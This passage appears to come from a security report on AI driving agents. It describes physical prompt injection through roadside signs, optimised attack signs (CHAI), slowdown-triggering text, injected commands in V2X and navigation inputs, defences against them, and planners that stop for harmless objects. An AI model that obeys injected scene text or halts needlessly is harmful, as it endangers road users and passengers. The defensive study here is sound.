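Sun and colleagues recommend checking camera-based decisions against maps, satellite positioning and inertial sensors over longer periods. Simply comparing the car's position with its planned route should reveal the first wrong turn. But if the car then just plans a new route, the attacker can try again at the next junction. After repeated wrong turns behind the same vehicle, the car could instead drop back or let other traffic in between so that it no longer has a clear view of the display.

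## Text on signs and in messages that the model takes as an instruction

A driving agent built on a language model can read, so an attacker can give it written instructions, which the patches and displays in the previous experiments did not contain. A conventional sign detector chooses from a fixed list of sign types, so an attacker can make it report a speed limit that does not exist but cannot use a sign to give it a new task. A language model may read every word on a sign correctly and then follow them as instructions, which is prompt injection through the physical scene.

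Text in images misled vision models even before those models could follow instructions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, recounts how researchers found early on that CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, classified an object as whatever was handwritten on a label stuck to it. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

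Those models gave wrong answers about what was in front of the camera. A model misled by prompt injection can describe the scene correctly and still make the wrong decision. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) explains that the sensor can work perfectly while the robot treats evidence about its surroundings as a command.

### Written instructions that drivers must follow

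A car has to follow some instructions from strangers, because traffic depends on them. A flagger, a road worker who directs vehicles past a work site, may hold a sign that contradicts the map, the lane markings and the planned route. Drivers have to obey the flagger, but a camera cannot check the flagger's credentials. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites online videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with flaggers who were trying to communicate through signs.

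*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with three signs that software cannot tell apart by their wording, because they all read "TURN RIGHT". One directs the car around a roadblock. Another is irrelevant to the journey, such as one for a car park. An attacker has put up the third to send the car off a cliff.

Chang and colleagues tested seven models on household tasks and image editing, with written instructions added to the pictures. Most of the models detected the text more than 80% of the time but often did not use it. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. Such resistance would be of little value on a road, where a car also has to follow genuine signs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 11.5% of the misleading instructions and 9.3% of the helpful ones.

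### Signs designed for the model

Burbano and colleagues studied how an attacker could make a model follow a sign more reliably. They presented their attack, CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI), at the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

CHAI first uses a second language model to propose short phrases. That model receives feedback on which ones changed the target model's answer, then proposes more. Software then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most images of a scene. The attacker does not need access to the target model's internal workings, but must be able to query it and know the standing instructions its developer gave it.

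The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance, but optimising both worked best. In a test where a drone chose a roof for an emergency landing, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours misled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time. The rate was 25.5% for a well-chosen phrase in plain colours and 72.8% when both were optimised.

The driving test used DriveLM, which asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action. The images came from nuScenes recordings, and the researchers added the signs digitally. In a third test, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker labelled a different car as the police car. The researchers also tested printed signs in a corridor with a small robotic car.

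The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attacked | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving decisions | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
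| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's rates were almost the same on the images used to design the signs, at 81.8% for driving, 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for the search. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for the search, which do not match the paper's tables.

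InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's driving action in a third of cases with no sign present, so adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. The sign raised GPT-4o's rate by about 80 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher attack success rates on new images to its better text recognition, so this skill may have made the model easier to attack.

In the corridor, a second small car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision in its explanation, but still told the car to proceed because of the sign. In the earlier simulations, the billboard patches had often removed the pedestrian from the model's description. Here the explanation still included the hazard, so software that compared the explanation with the command could have found the contradiction.

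### From a corridor to a road

The corridor results show that printed signs still work when a real camera photographs them under different lighting. They are weaker evidence about collisions, because Burbano and colleagues calculated the success rates from the command the model gave for each photograph. Their set-up includes no radar, lidar, map or safety check that could overrule the command and brake for the obstacle.

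A false instruction to turn or stop would be harder to detect with other sensors, because both actions can be physically safe. The driving photographs are more relevant to this case than the corridor, but only the drone landing was tested in a closed loop. In simulation, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs with the sign.

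In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (January 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot query the target system and does not know what its user has asked for. They generated many possible instructions, kept those that another model could read most reliably, and placed them where a vision model's attention was strongest.

The tests covered ten models in two simulators, with questions about the scene, planning and navigation. Attack success rates ranged from 16% to 98%, and most were above 70%. In tests with a small ground vehicle and printed text, the rates for six models were between 80% and 98%. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained a chosen word. In the question-answering tests, this could include answers in which the model quoted the sign while refusing to obey it.

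Addressing the model by name made the instruction more effective. The researchers told four models that their name was Nova. All four ignored an instruction addressed to Bob and followed one addressed to Nova. Keeping an agent's name secret would offer only partial protection, because two of the four also followed an instruction that named no one.

With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% when the text was 1 metre from the vehicle to 82% at 3 metres and 36% at 5 metres. It also fell to 30% when rough ground blurred the images and to 12% when the camera viewed the text from an angle of 60 degrees. Darkness made little difference.

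The attack depends on how large the text appears in the image, so an attacker can compensate for distance with a bigger sign. A sheet 1.8 metres wide looks the same size at 30 metres as a 30 cm sheet does at 5. A smaller sign would be readable only briefly, as with the pulsed light, unless it was on the vehicle ahead.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are poor estimates for late-2026 models. Tests on full-size cars are becoming more practical. *DrivingBench* (2026) examines whether general-purpose vision-language models can drive a Toyota Corolla, and researchers could repeat the sign experiments on a similar platform.

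### Text that delays the decision

An attacker can also do harm by making the model take too long to decide, even if the decision stays the same. An answer with five times as many tokens takes roughly five times as long to generate. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) looks for text that makes a model write much more than the task requires.

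The researchers placed four such texts on 3,000 road photographs and asked three models for a one-sentence driving decision. Every text slowed every model, multiplying response time by 1.15 to 2.24 for Kimi-VL, 1.81 to 3.11 for Qwen3-VL, and 2.25 to 6.96 for Gemma 3. The researchers had developed the texts using Gemma 3, so the results for the other two models are better evidence that the attack works on models it wasn't developed on.

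The texts that delayed the models posed a second problem that conflicted with the driving task. The amount of text does not explain the delay, since unrelated text changed response times by no more than 4% in a comparison on 100 photographs. In one example, the model kept correcting itself as it tried to reconcile an imagined dilemma with the road in the photograph. It took 47.7 seconds to answer, compared with 8.2 seconds when the photograph contained unrelated text.

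Even 8.2 seconds would be too slow for driving, so the relative increase is more informative than the times. If a faster model normally took 0.2 seconds, a sevenfold increase would raise that to 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 19 metres before making a new decision, compared with about 3 metres normally.

Han and colleagues also placed a printed text about 2 metres from a robotic vehicle's camera in an office. The delay increased 4.74-fold with Kimi-VL and about twofold with the other two models. The scene was static and the vehicle did not drive, so the experiment confirms the delay but does not show that it would cause an accident.

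Models such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge save time by reasoning in writing only when necessary. They might be especially vulnerable to text that makes a scene seem complicated, because it could make them reason in writing when they don't need to and lose the time they would have saved. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Delays are simpler to remedy than false instructions, because software can measure them without understanding the text. Han and colleagues recommend limits on time and answer length, with a switch to a simpler decision method when the model approaches them. Software could also react early, since in their tests the first 32 tokens of an answer were a good indication of how long the whole answer would take. The fallback has to be chosen with care, because if the car stops whenever the model runs out of time, an attacker can use the same sign to stop traffic.

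### Harmful text in a correctly signed message

Text can also reach the agent without passing through a camera. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) simulates an attacker who inserts a command into a driving model's text input, for example through compromised navigation software or a cloud service. A short command to disregard everything else overrode the camera images. However, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that another model, Alpamayo, mostly ignored commands in clean text.

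Text commands could also reach the model over V2X radio. The basic messages about a vehicle's position and motion are numeric, but Dewangan and Msahli list several kinds of text that can accompany V2X data, including hazard descriptions, roadside advisories and maintenance notices. An insider can write a command in one of these and sign it with a valid key. It then passes the signature check, which does not cover the meaning of the text.

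Dewangan and Msahli assume that messages carry valid signatures, and their system, Guarded-V2X, examines the text. A filter first looks for known signs of an attack, such as typical injection phrases and characters that imitate ordinary letters. A small classifier with 110 million parameters then scores the message for risk. At the chosen setting, it wrongly blocked 2.7% of harmless messages and missed 2.0% of malicious ones.

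A larger language model interprets the messages that remain. It can consult only documents with a verified origin, and it must answer in a fixed format that software can check before the process continues. In the final check, several judges vote on the proposed action. They receive the action type, the risk score and the name of any software tool involved, but not the message, so an attacker cannot address them directly.

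The system produced no unsafe responses in 500 multi-turn trials, in which an attacker prepared the model with one message and gave the harmful instruction in a later one. However, the unprotected models produced only three unsafe responses in the same test, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With no failures in 500 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

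The trials also seem to have been a weak test. In an earlier test that put the harmful instruction in a single message, the unprotected models accepted every attack. An incomplete version of Guarded-V2X, without the judges or the final classifier setting, let through 55% to 58% of those attacks. Dewangan and Msahli report that less than 5% of attacks of any type got past the complete system, but rerunning the earlier test on that system would have been clearer evidence.

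The 118-millisecond delay covers only the checks. With the large central model used in the 500 trials, a complete response took about 4 seconds. That would be acceptable for the advisory services the system is meant for, such as notices of roadworks several kilometres ahead, but not for a warning about a stopped vehicle. Most of the test messages were simulated.

The fixed format limits an attacker because the model cannot carry out an action that is not on the list. It offers less protection when the attacker wants a permitted action. If the list includes a recommendation to slow down, a false notice could produce that recommendation in valid form, and the judges would have no reason to object because they never see the notice.

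### Ignoring, authenticating and judging text

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore any text it sees. *Extended to Reality* (2026), which tests prompt injection in three-dimensional scenes, reports that attacks succeeded about 63% to 65% of the time with no defence, and still succeeded about 39% to 42% of the time when the model was told to ignore the text on the suspicious object. The model does not reliably follow the defensive instruction over the attacker's text.

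Software can instead cover the text before the model receives the image. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text was the most effective of their defences, but it removed signs that the task required. Masking only suspicious words kept more useful signs but missed attacks written in ordinary language.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines masking text in the images given to a robot arm's model, and using a second query to have the same model check whether its plan follows the original command. An arm that sorts objects may not need to read their labels, but masking would also hide the STOP signs that a car needs to see. The second query has a weakness too, because the model receives the same image and the text could mislead it again.

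A carmaker could leave standard signs to a conventional detector and mask all other text. The posters and stickers described earlier could still fool the detector, but nobody could give it a new task. The car would also be unable to read an unusual diversion notice or a handwritten board at an accident.

Authentication would let the car check who issued a sign, perhaps through a signed radio message that accompanies it. *CATS* (2025), a system for establishing trust between cooperating vehicles, checked certificates and signatures in less than 10 milliseconds on all three processors tested. Issuing credentials for every permanent sign, temporary board and flagger would be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Until nearly all of them had credentials, a car could not treat a missing signature as evidence of an attack.

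Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication suits a closed group, such as a household that shares a smart speaker, but not a public street or a disaster zone. Authentication would also miss some false instructions, because a genuine sign that somebody has moved to another road is still authentic unless its credential records where it belongs.

They conclude that a machine must judge whether an instruction suits the machine's surroundings, physical state and task. Chang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with three agents. The first lists the instructions in the image, the second decides whether they should take priority over the user's request, and the third makes the plan. The table shows how often five of the seven models followed each kind of text.

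| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Helpful text, no defence | Misleading text, with defence | Helpful text, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Both steps were necessary. Gemini followed 36% of the misleading instructions with only the reading agent, far more than with no defence. With only the deciding agent, it followed almost no instructions, misleading or not.

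These results are the most encouraging for any defense, but the test examples may have been easier to judge than those a car would meet. The helpful texts were mostly warnings, such as a notice that a microwave oven was out of use or that a picture must not be edited. The misleading ones mostly demanded a new action, such as throwing a credit card into a bin. An agent could therefore do well by accepting warnings and rejecting new tasks. On the road, such an agent would accept a false notice of a closure or a lower speed limit, because these notices are warnings and fit the situation.

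*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends defining what an agent may do in response to text in the scene, as well as judging what the text means. For example, a carmaker could let signs make the car slow down or stop, but never ignore an obstacle or a red light. This rule would have blocked the false command to proceed in the corridor. Signs could still cause unnecessary stops, and the car would wait at a red light even when a genuine flagger was directing traffic through it.

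## What a rule-based safety check stops and what it lets through

No carmaker can guarantee that the agent will never act on a false message, sign or scene summary, so the safety check is there to stop the dangerous proposals that result. Engineers can test and certify its fixed rules more easily than a language model's reasoning. The check doesn't follow written instructions, so an attacker can't write one that makes it ignore a rule. But it compares each proposal with a description of the road, which an attacker may have falsified.

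### What the check tests

Eslami and Yu's rules on distance, acceleration, road geometry and traffic law would have caught several failures in earlier experiments, given accurate data. A distance rule would have blocked the command to proceed towards the car in the corridor, and a road-geometry rule would have blocked the right turn towards the concrete barrier.

The more outside information a rule needs, the more ways an attacker has to defeat it. An acceleration limit needs little more than the proposal and the car's own motion. A distance rule also needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles. Rules about road geometry need a map and the car's position, and rules based on traffic law need information about signs, signals and temporary restrictions.

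A legal rule can even help the attacker. If the check and the agent both take the speed limit from the same false roadworks notice, the check will reject a correct proposal to drive at 80 km/h and accept one to drive at 40 km/h.

### The safe following distance

The best-known distance rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into requirements for a self-driving car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. The rule assumes that the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes hard. The follower may keep accelerating until it responds, and then brakes more gently than the vehicle ahead. The gap is safe if the two still don't collide. The smallest safe gap is

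*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *d*, the gap between the front of the follower and the back of the vehicle ahead
- *v*, the follower's speed
- *u*, the speed of the vehicle ahead
- *ρ*, the follower's response time
- *a*, the follower's greatest acceleration during the response time
- *b*, the gentlest braking that the follower guarantees after it responds
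- *B*, the hardest braking that the rule expects from the vehicle ahead

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 12.5 metres during the response time, plus 0.25 metres because it may be accelerating. It is then travelling at 26 metres per second and needs another 84.5 metres to stop. The vehicle ahead stops in about 39.1 metres. The safe gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. If the object ahead is stationary, the last term is zero and the safe gap is about 97 metres.

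When the gap is too small, the follower must respond within *ρ* seconds and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car stops. A stopped car must not start while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that obeys these rules never hits the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) examines the rules with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a model meets its requirements.

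The guarantee depends on the chosen values. Raising *B* from 8 to 10 increases the safe gap in the example from 58 to 66 metres. With an unlimited *B*, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to help set the values, because the choice determines how much caution the law requires.

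### Correct arithmetic with false data

The proof concerns the driving decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat hardware and software faults separately, and they judge the decision on the assumption that the hardware and software work correctly. An attacker who falsifies the car's data violates that assumption without changing the formula.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second with nothing ahead of it when it receives a false report of a stationary vehicle 95 metres away. The formula requires a gap of at least 97 metres, so the check makes the car brake, even if the agent has proposed to continue. A driver 30 metres behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react will cover 37.5 metres before braking, and must then brake harder than the car in front to avoid a collision. The check has applied its rule correctly, but braking for a false report has created a risk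 of a rear-end collision.

If an attacker instead hides a real stationary vehicle, the check has no object to measure a distance to, so it does not require the car to brake. Suppose the car detects the vehicle only at 40 metres. It travels 12.5 metres before responding, which leaves 27.5 metres for braking. Even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it would hit the vehicle at about 49 km/h.

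Wrong numbers about a real vehicle can also make the check give a wrong result. Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 25 metres per second, but the car's internal network reports the car's speed as 15. Radar measures the other vehicle's speed relative to the car, so the software would calculate 15 for that vehicle too. The formula would then give a safe gap of about 26 metres, less than half the correct distance.

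Eslami and Yu expect failures of this kind to be common. They describe how each of their fifteen threats could produce a proposal that gets past the check, usually because the proposal respects the physical limits. These are predictions, and their two experiments tested only proposals to drive more slowly. The outcomes fall into three groups:

| Agent's proposal | Data the check uses | Example | Result |
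|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Accurate | Closing to 30 m behind a vehicle when both travel at 25 m/s | The check rejects it |
| Unsafe | Falsified in the same way as the agent's | Continuing towards a stopped lorry that is missing from the data | The check accepts it |
| Within the safety limits but wrong | Accurate or falsified | Crawling, stopping or taking another route for no good reason | The check accepts it |

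More accurate data about nearby objects would move some cases from the second row to the first, but it would do little for those in the third. For example, the cars that followed an attacker's display to another destination mostly obeyed the traffic rules, so a check would have had little to reject.

### Crawling on a fast road

In the false speed-limit experiment, one target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h, or from 25 to 10 metres per second. With the values used above, a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind one travelling at 25 needs no gap, because the formula's result is negative. The attack therefore makes the check even less likely to intervene.

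The danger is a vehicle approaching from behind. If it is travelling at 25 metres per second and the car at 10, it needs a gap of 91 metres to be safe, compared with 58 metres if both were travelling at 25. The gap closes by 15 metres every second, so it shrinks by 30 metres if the driver behind looks away for two seconds. If neither vehicle changes speed, they collide at a relative speed of 54 km/h.

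Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the approaching driver would normally be responsible, because one of its basic rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The system is designed to keep the car from causing an accident, but the car can still be in one that someone else causes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a driving policy to be useful as well as safe, and warn that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

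A carmaker could add a rule against driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. This would catch the 36 km/h proposal if other vehicles were passing at 90 km/h, but it would also stop a car from slowing down for ice or a pedestrian on the hard shoulder. To distinguish these cases, the check would need the reason for slowing down, which simple physical limits cannot establish.

### Planners that stop for harmless objects

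An attacker may not need false data to stop a car. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, the main earlier study of this problem, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that make planning software give up a normal manoeuvre. They assumed an attacker who could leave cardboard boxes or bicycles beside the road, or drive another vehicle, but could not tamper with the car's software or put an obstacle directly in its path.

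PlanFuzz, the researchers' testing tool, starts with a traffic scene and repeatedly changes the objects in it. It keeps each object within limits that should leave the car free to continue, such as staying outside the lane. If the planner stops the car anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. The tool also measures how close the planner came to changing each decision, so it can focus on the scenes most likely to reveal a flaw.

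The tests covered three planners from Apollo and Autoware and began with nearly 12,000 scenes. PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulations and tests with recorded data from real vehicles, one car stopped permanently on an empty road because of boxes that were entirely off the road. Another abandoned a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that showed no sign of changing lanes.

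One of the flaws shows how a reasonable safety margin can cause this. Apollo's planner assumed a car 2.11 metres wide and added 0.4 metres of clearance to every obstacle, even those outside the lane. The planner therefore needed 2.91 metres between objects on opposite sides. At 2.9 metres, it treated the lane as blocked, although a car in the middle would have had almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side.

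Better sensors would not have helped, because the planner already had correct information about the boxes. Nor would a distance check placed after the planner, because such a check would not reject a stop. The results apply to hand-written planning rules in software that is now several years old, and may not carry over to the larger learned models that robotaxi companies use in 2026. Those companies still have an incentive to make their cars cautious, because one fatal crash can do a company far more damage than many unnecessary stops.

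Wan and colleagues argue that needless stops can also be dangerous. An attacker could choose a motorway exit where sudden braking is likely to cause a collision, or block the road outside a fire station. They also describe a video in which traffic cones held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes without blocking the road. The car asked remote operators for help twice, which made the problem worse, and a road crew had to come. The cause was never officially confirmed, but the display inside showed that the car had detected its surroundings correctly.

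### Robotaxis that stopped together

The clearest evidence about the effects of needless stopping comes from unplanned incidents. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service.

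SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. That delay shows that a stationary robotaxi can harm people outside it.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars normally send 50. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting and a new request takes 10 minutes to answer. An attacker who made many cars uncertain at the same time could produce the same queue. Eslami and Yu gave excessive questions one of their lowest scores for a self-driving car, but they were considering the car's user rather than a control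 room that serves a whole city.

The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that it affected at least 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service. Some passengers reportedly waited nearly two hours, and some were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries.

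凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud servers. This triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, a fallback meant to leave a car as safe as possible when it can't continue. Here, the cars stopped where they were, and vehicles behind ran into some of them. Baidu has not confirmed the commentary's explanation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted in September that the company had still not published the cause, although service had resumed in parts of the city in August.

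| Date and place | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025, San Francisco | Waymo cars waited at dark junctions | Power failure and a backlog of requests to remote staff |
| 31 March 2026, Wuhan | At least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic | "System failure", according to police; lost contact with the cloud, according to 凤凰网科技 |
| 4 July 2026, San Francisco | Waymo cars blocked traffic | Batteries ran out in gridlock |

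*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes the last of these. None of the three is known to have been an attack. The San Francisco stoppages had ordinary causes. The police account of the Wuhan incident suggests a malfunction, but the evidence there is weaker because no investigation has been published.

These accidents still matter for security because an attacker could exploit the same responses. If a fleet stops whenever it loses contact with its servers, jamming the mobile network or disabling a server could halt many cars without deceiving any of them about the road, even though each car might be following its safety rule correctly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis would be especially dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire, when communications are also likely to fail. Philip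 Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a failure regulators should require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

Chinese regulators first suspended new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. A draft national standard was completed in June. According to 凤凰网科技, it requires a car to choose a reasonable response using its own systems when communication is unreliable or remote help fails. A car that can still drive itself to the roadside obstructs traffic much less than one that stops in the middle lane.

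To remedy this, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This means fewer questions, but the cars now rely on one more remote source to be correct.

Making cars less hesitant can also lead them to drive where they shouldn't. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. A distance rule would let a car enter a closed lane if the lane were empty. To keep the car out, the check would need information about the closure, and an attacker can fake that kind of information.

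### A check with its own sensors

If the check had its own sensors and processed their data separately, it could avoid relying on the same false data as the agent. Suppose tampered fusion software removes a stopped lorry from the scene summary. A radar connected directly to the check would still measure the lorry's distance, and the check would make the car brake. A false V2X message or a corrupted memory would not change that measurement.

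Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that at least two independent subsystems should detect every object, partly because this makes safety easier to demonstrate. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Demonstrating this by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to restart after every change to the planning software. If two independent subsystems each missed a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours, and engineers could test each subsystem with far less data.

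Multiplying the two subsystems' failure probabilities works for independent, accidental failures, but not when an attacker misleads both subsystems at once. Two lidars of the same model would give little protection against a laser attack that works on that model. A lidar and a radar would be a better pair, because the attacker would have to falsify both light and radio waves and keep the two false pictures consistent. The subsystems also need separate software, power and network connections, or one compromised component could affect both.

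All of this costs money, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that expensive sensors and computers could keep autonomous cars from ever being produced in the millions. A second set of sensors also needs its own calibration and maintenance. The expense may be easier to justify for a robotaxi, which earns money all day, than for a private car.

Adding a second subsystem also causes more false alarms if either one can make the car brake. Suppose each subsystem reports a nonexistent obstacle once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would make about 10 needless stops a day with one subsystem and about 20 with two. Requiring both to agree before the car brakes would prevent nearly all of these stops but, as with fusion, would make it easier to hide a real vehicle.

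The safe distance partly solves this problem because it shows how long the car can wait. If one subsystem reports a stationary obstacle 150 metres ahead and the other doesn't, a car travelling at 25 metres per second has about two seconds before the gap shrinks to the safe distance of 97 metres. In that time, it can slow down gently and take more measurements. If the obstacle first appears at 60 metres, the car has no time to resolve the disagreement and has to brake.

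Independent sensors help much less with proposals that are safe but wrong. A radar can confirm that the road ahead is clear, but not that a speed limit is genuine or that a detour is necessary. The AI monitor that Eslami and Yu consider a future option could report such proposals to the check but could not override it. If the monitor failed or was overloaded, the car would fall back on the fixed rules or on cautious default behaviour. Eslami and Yu also suggest reducing the agents' autonomy when the car detects a threat, but warn that attackers might provoke this reduction on purpose. An attacker could also make the car crawl or stop by overloading the monitor to trigger the cautious defaults.

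## Checking sources before the agent relies on them

By the time the safety check examines what the agent proposes, the agent may already have accepted a false report. A carmaker can also add checks earlier, where data passes from the sensors, radio and fusion software to the agent. These checks limit how far the agent may rely on each report, based on its source and what else supports it. They have received little attention. Wu, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 77 studies in *Securing automotive data flow* and found that research mostly treats the car's internal network, its V2X messages and its cloud connections in isolation. However, a false roadworks notice crosses from one of these to another on its way to the agent.

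### A record for each report

Suppose a car is on a motorway, 3 kilometres before an exit, when a roadside unit announces that the road is closed beyond it. A scene summary might contain only "motorway closed after next exit", which gives the agent little choice but to leave. With provenance, the agent would receive a fuller record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Motorway closed beyond the next exit |
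| Original source | One roadside unit, with a valid signature and permission to announce closures |
| Route to the agent | Directly by radio |
| Age | 40 seconds; expires after 10 minutes |
| Supporting evidence | None; the place is out of the sensors' view |
| Conflicting evidence | None |
| Probability that the report is true | 17% |
| Permitted uses | Seek confirmation; prepare another route |

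At 25 metres per second, the car has two minutes before it reaches the exit. The agent stays on the motorway, prepares another route and queries the road operator's server about the closure. If the operator has confirmed the closure with its own cameras, the probability rises to about 80%, and the agent proposes taking the exit. If the server only has a copy of the roadside unit's announcement, the probability stays at 17% and the car continues.

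How likely a closure must be before the car should leave the motorway depends on the delay each choice would cause. Suppose the detour adds 10 minutes, while driving into a real closure would add 30. The car should then take the detour if the probability of a closure is above one in three. At 17%, staying on the motorway adds an average of about 5 minutes, which is less than the detour, but at 80% it adds an average of 24.

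Fixed software should fill in the record and enforce the permitted uses, because a message could contain text that persuades a language model to trust it. Eslami and Yu suggest that a minimal coordinating component could apply such rules between the agents. They also want the car to record which observations, memories and tools influenced each proposal, so that engineers can spot gradual changes in behaviour and investigate incidents. Keeping these records takes computing power, and they leave designing a lightweight scheme to future work. An attacker who controls the fusion software could also falsify the records, so the radio receiver and sensors would need to sign their own entries.

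### Age, uncertainty and proof of origin

How old a report can be depends on how quickly the car has to act. After 40 seconds, a reported road closure is probably still in place, but a reported pedestrian has moved. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a limit for an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside unit for a green light. Before the unit grants the request, it needs evidence that nobody has tampered with its own software. When the unit decides, that evidence must be no older than the vehicle's travel time to the junction, measured from when it made the request.

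The researchers simulated the vehicle and the junction but used real computers and a real network. In 95% of 50 trials, the decision took no more than 0.56 seconds. The system renewed its evidence every 2 seconds, so the evidence could be up to 2.56 seconds old by the time of the decision. A vehicle travelling at 110 km/h covers about 78 metres in that time, so it would have to send its request at least that far from the junction. With fresh evidence, 17 metres would be enough. If the system renewed its evidence only every 10 seconds, the distance would be 323 metres.

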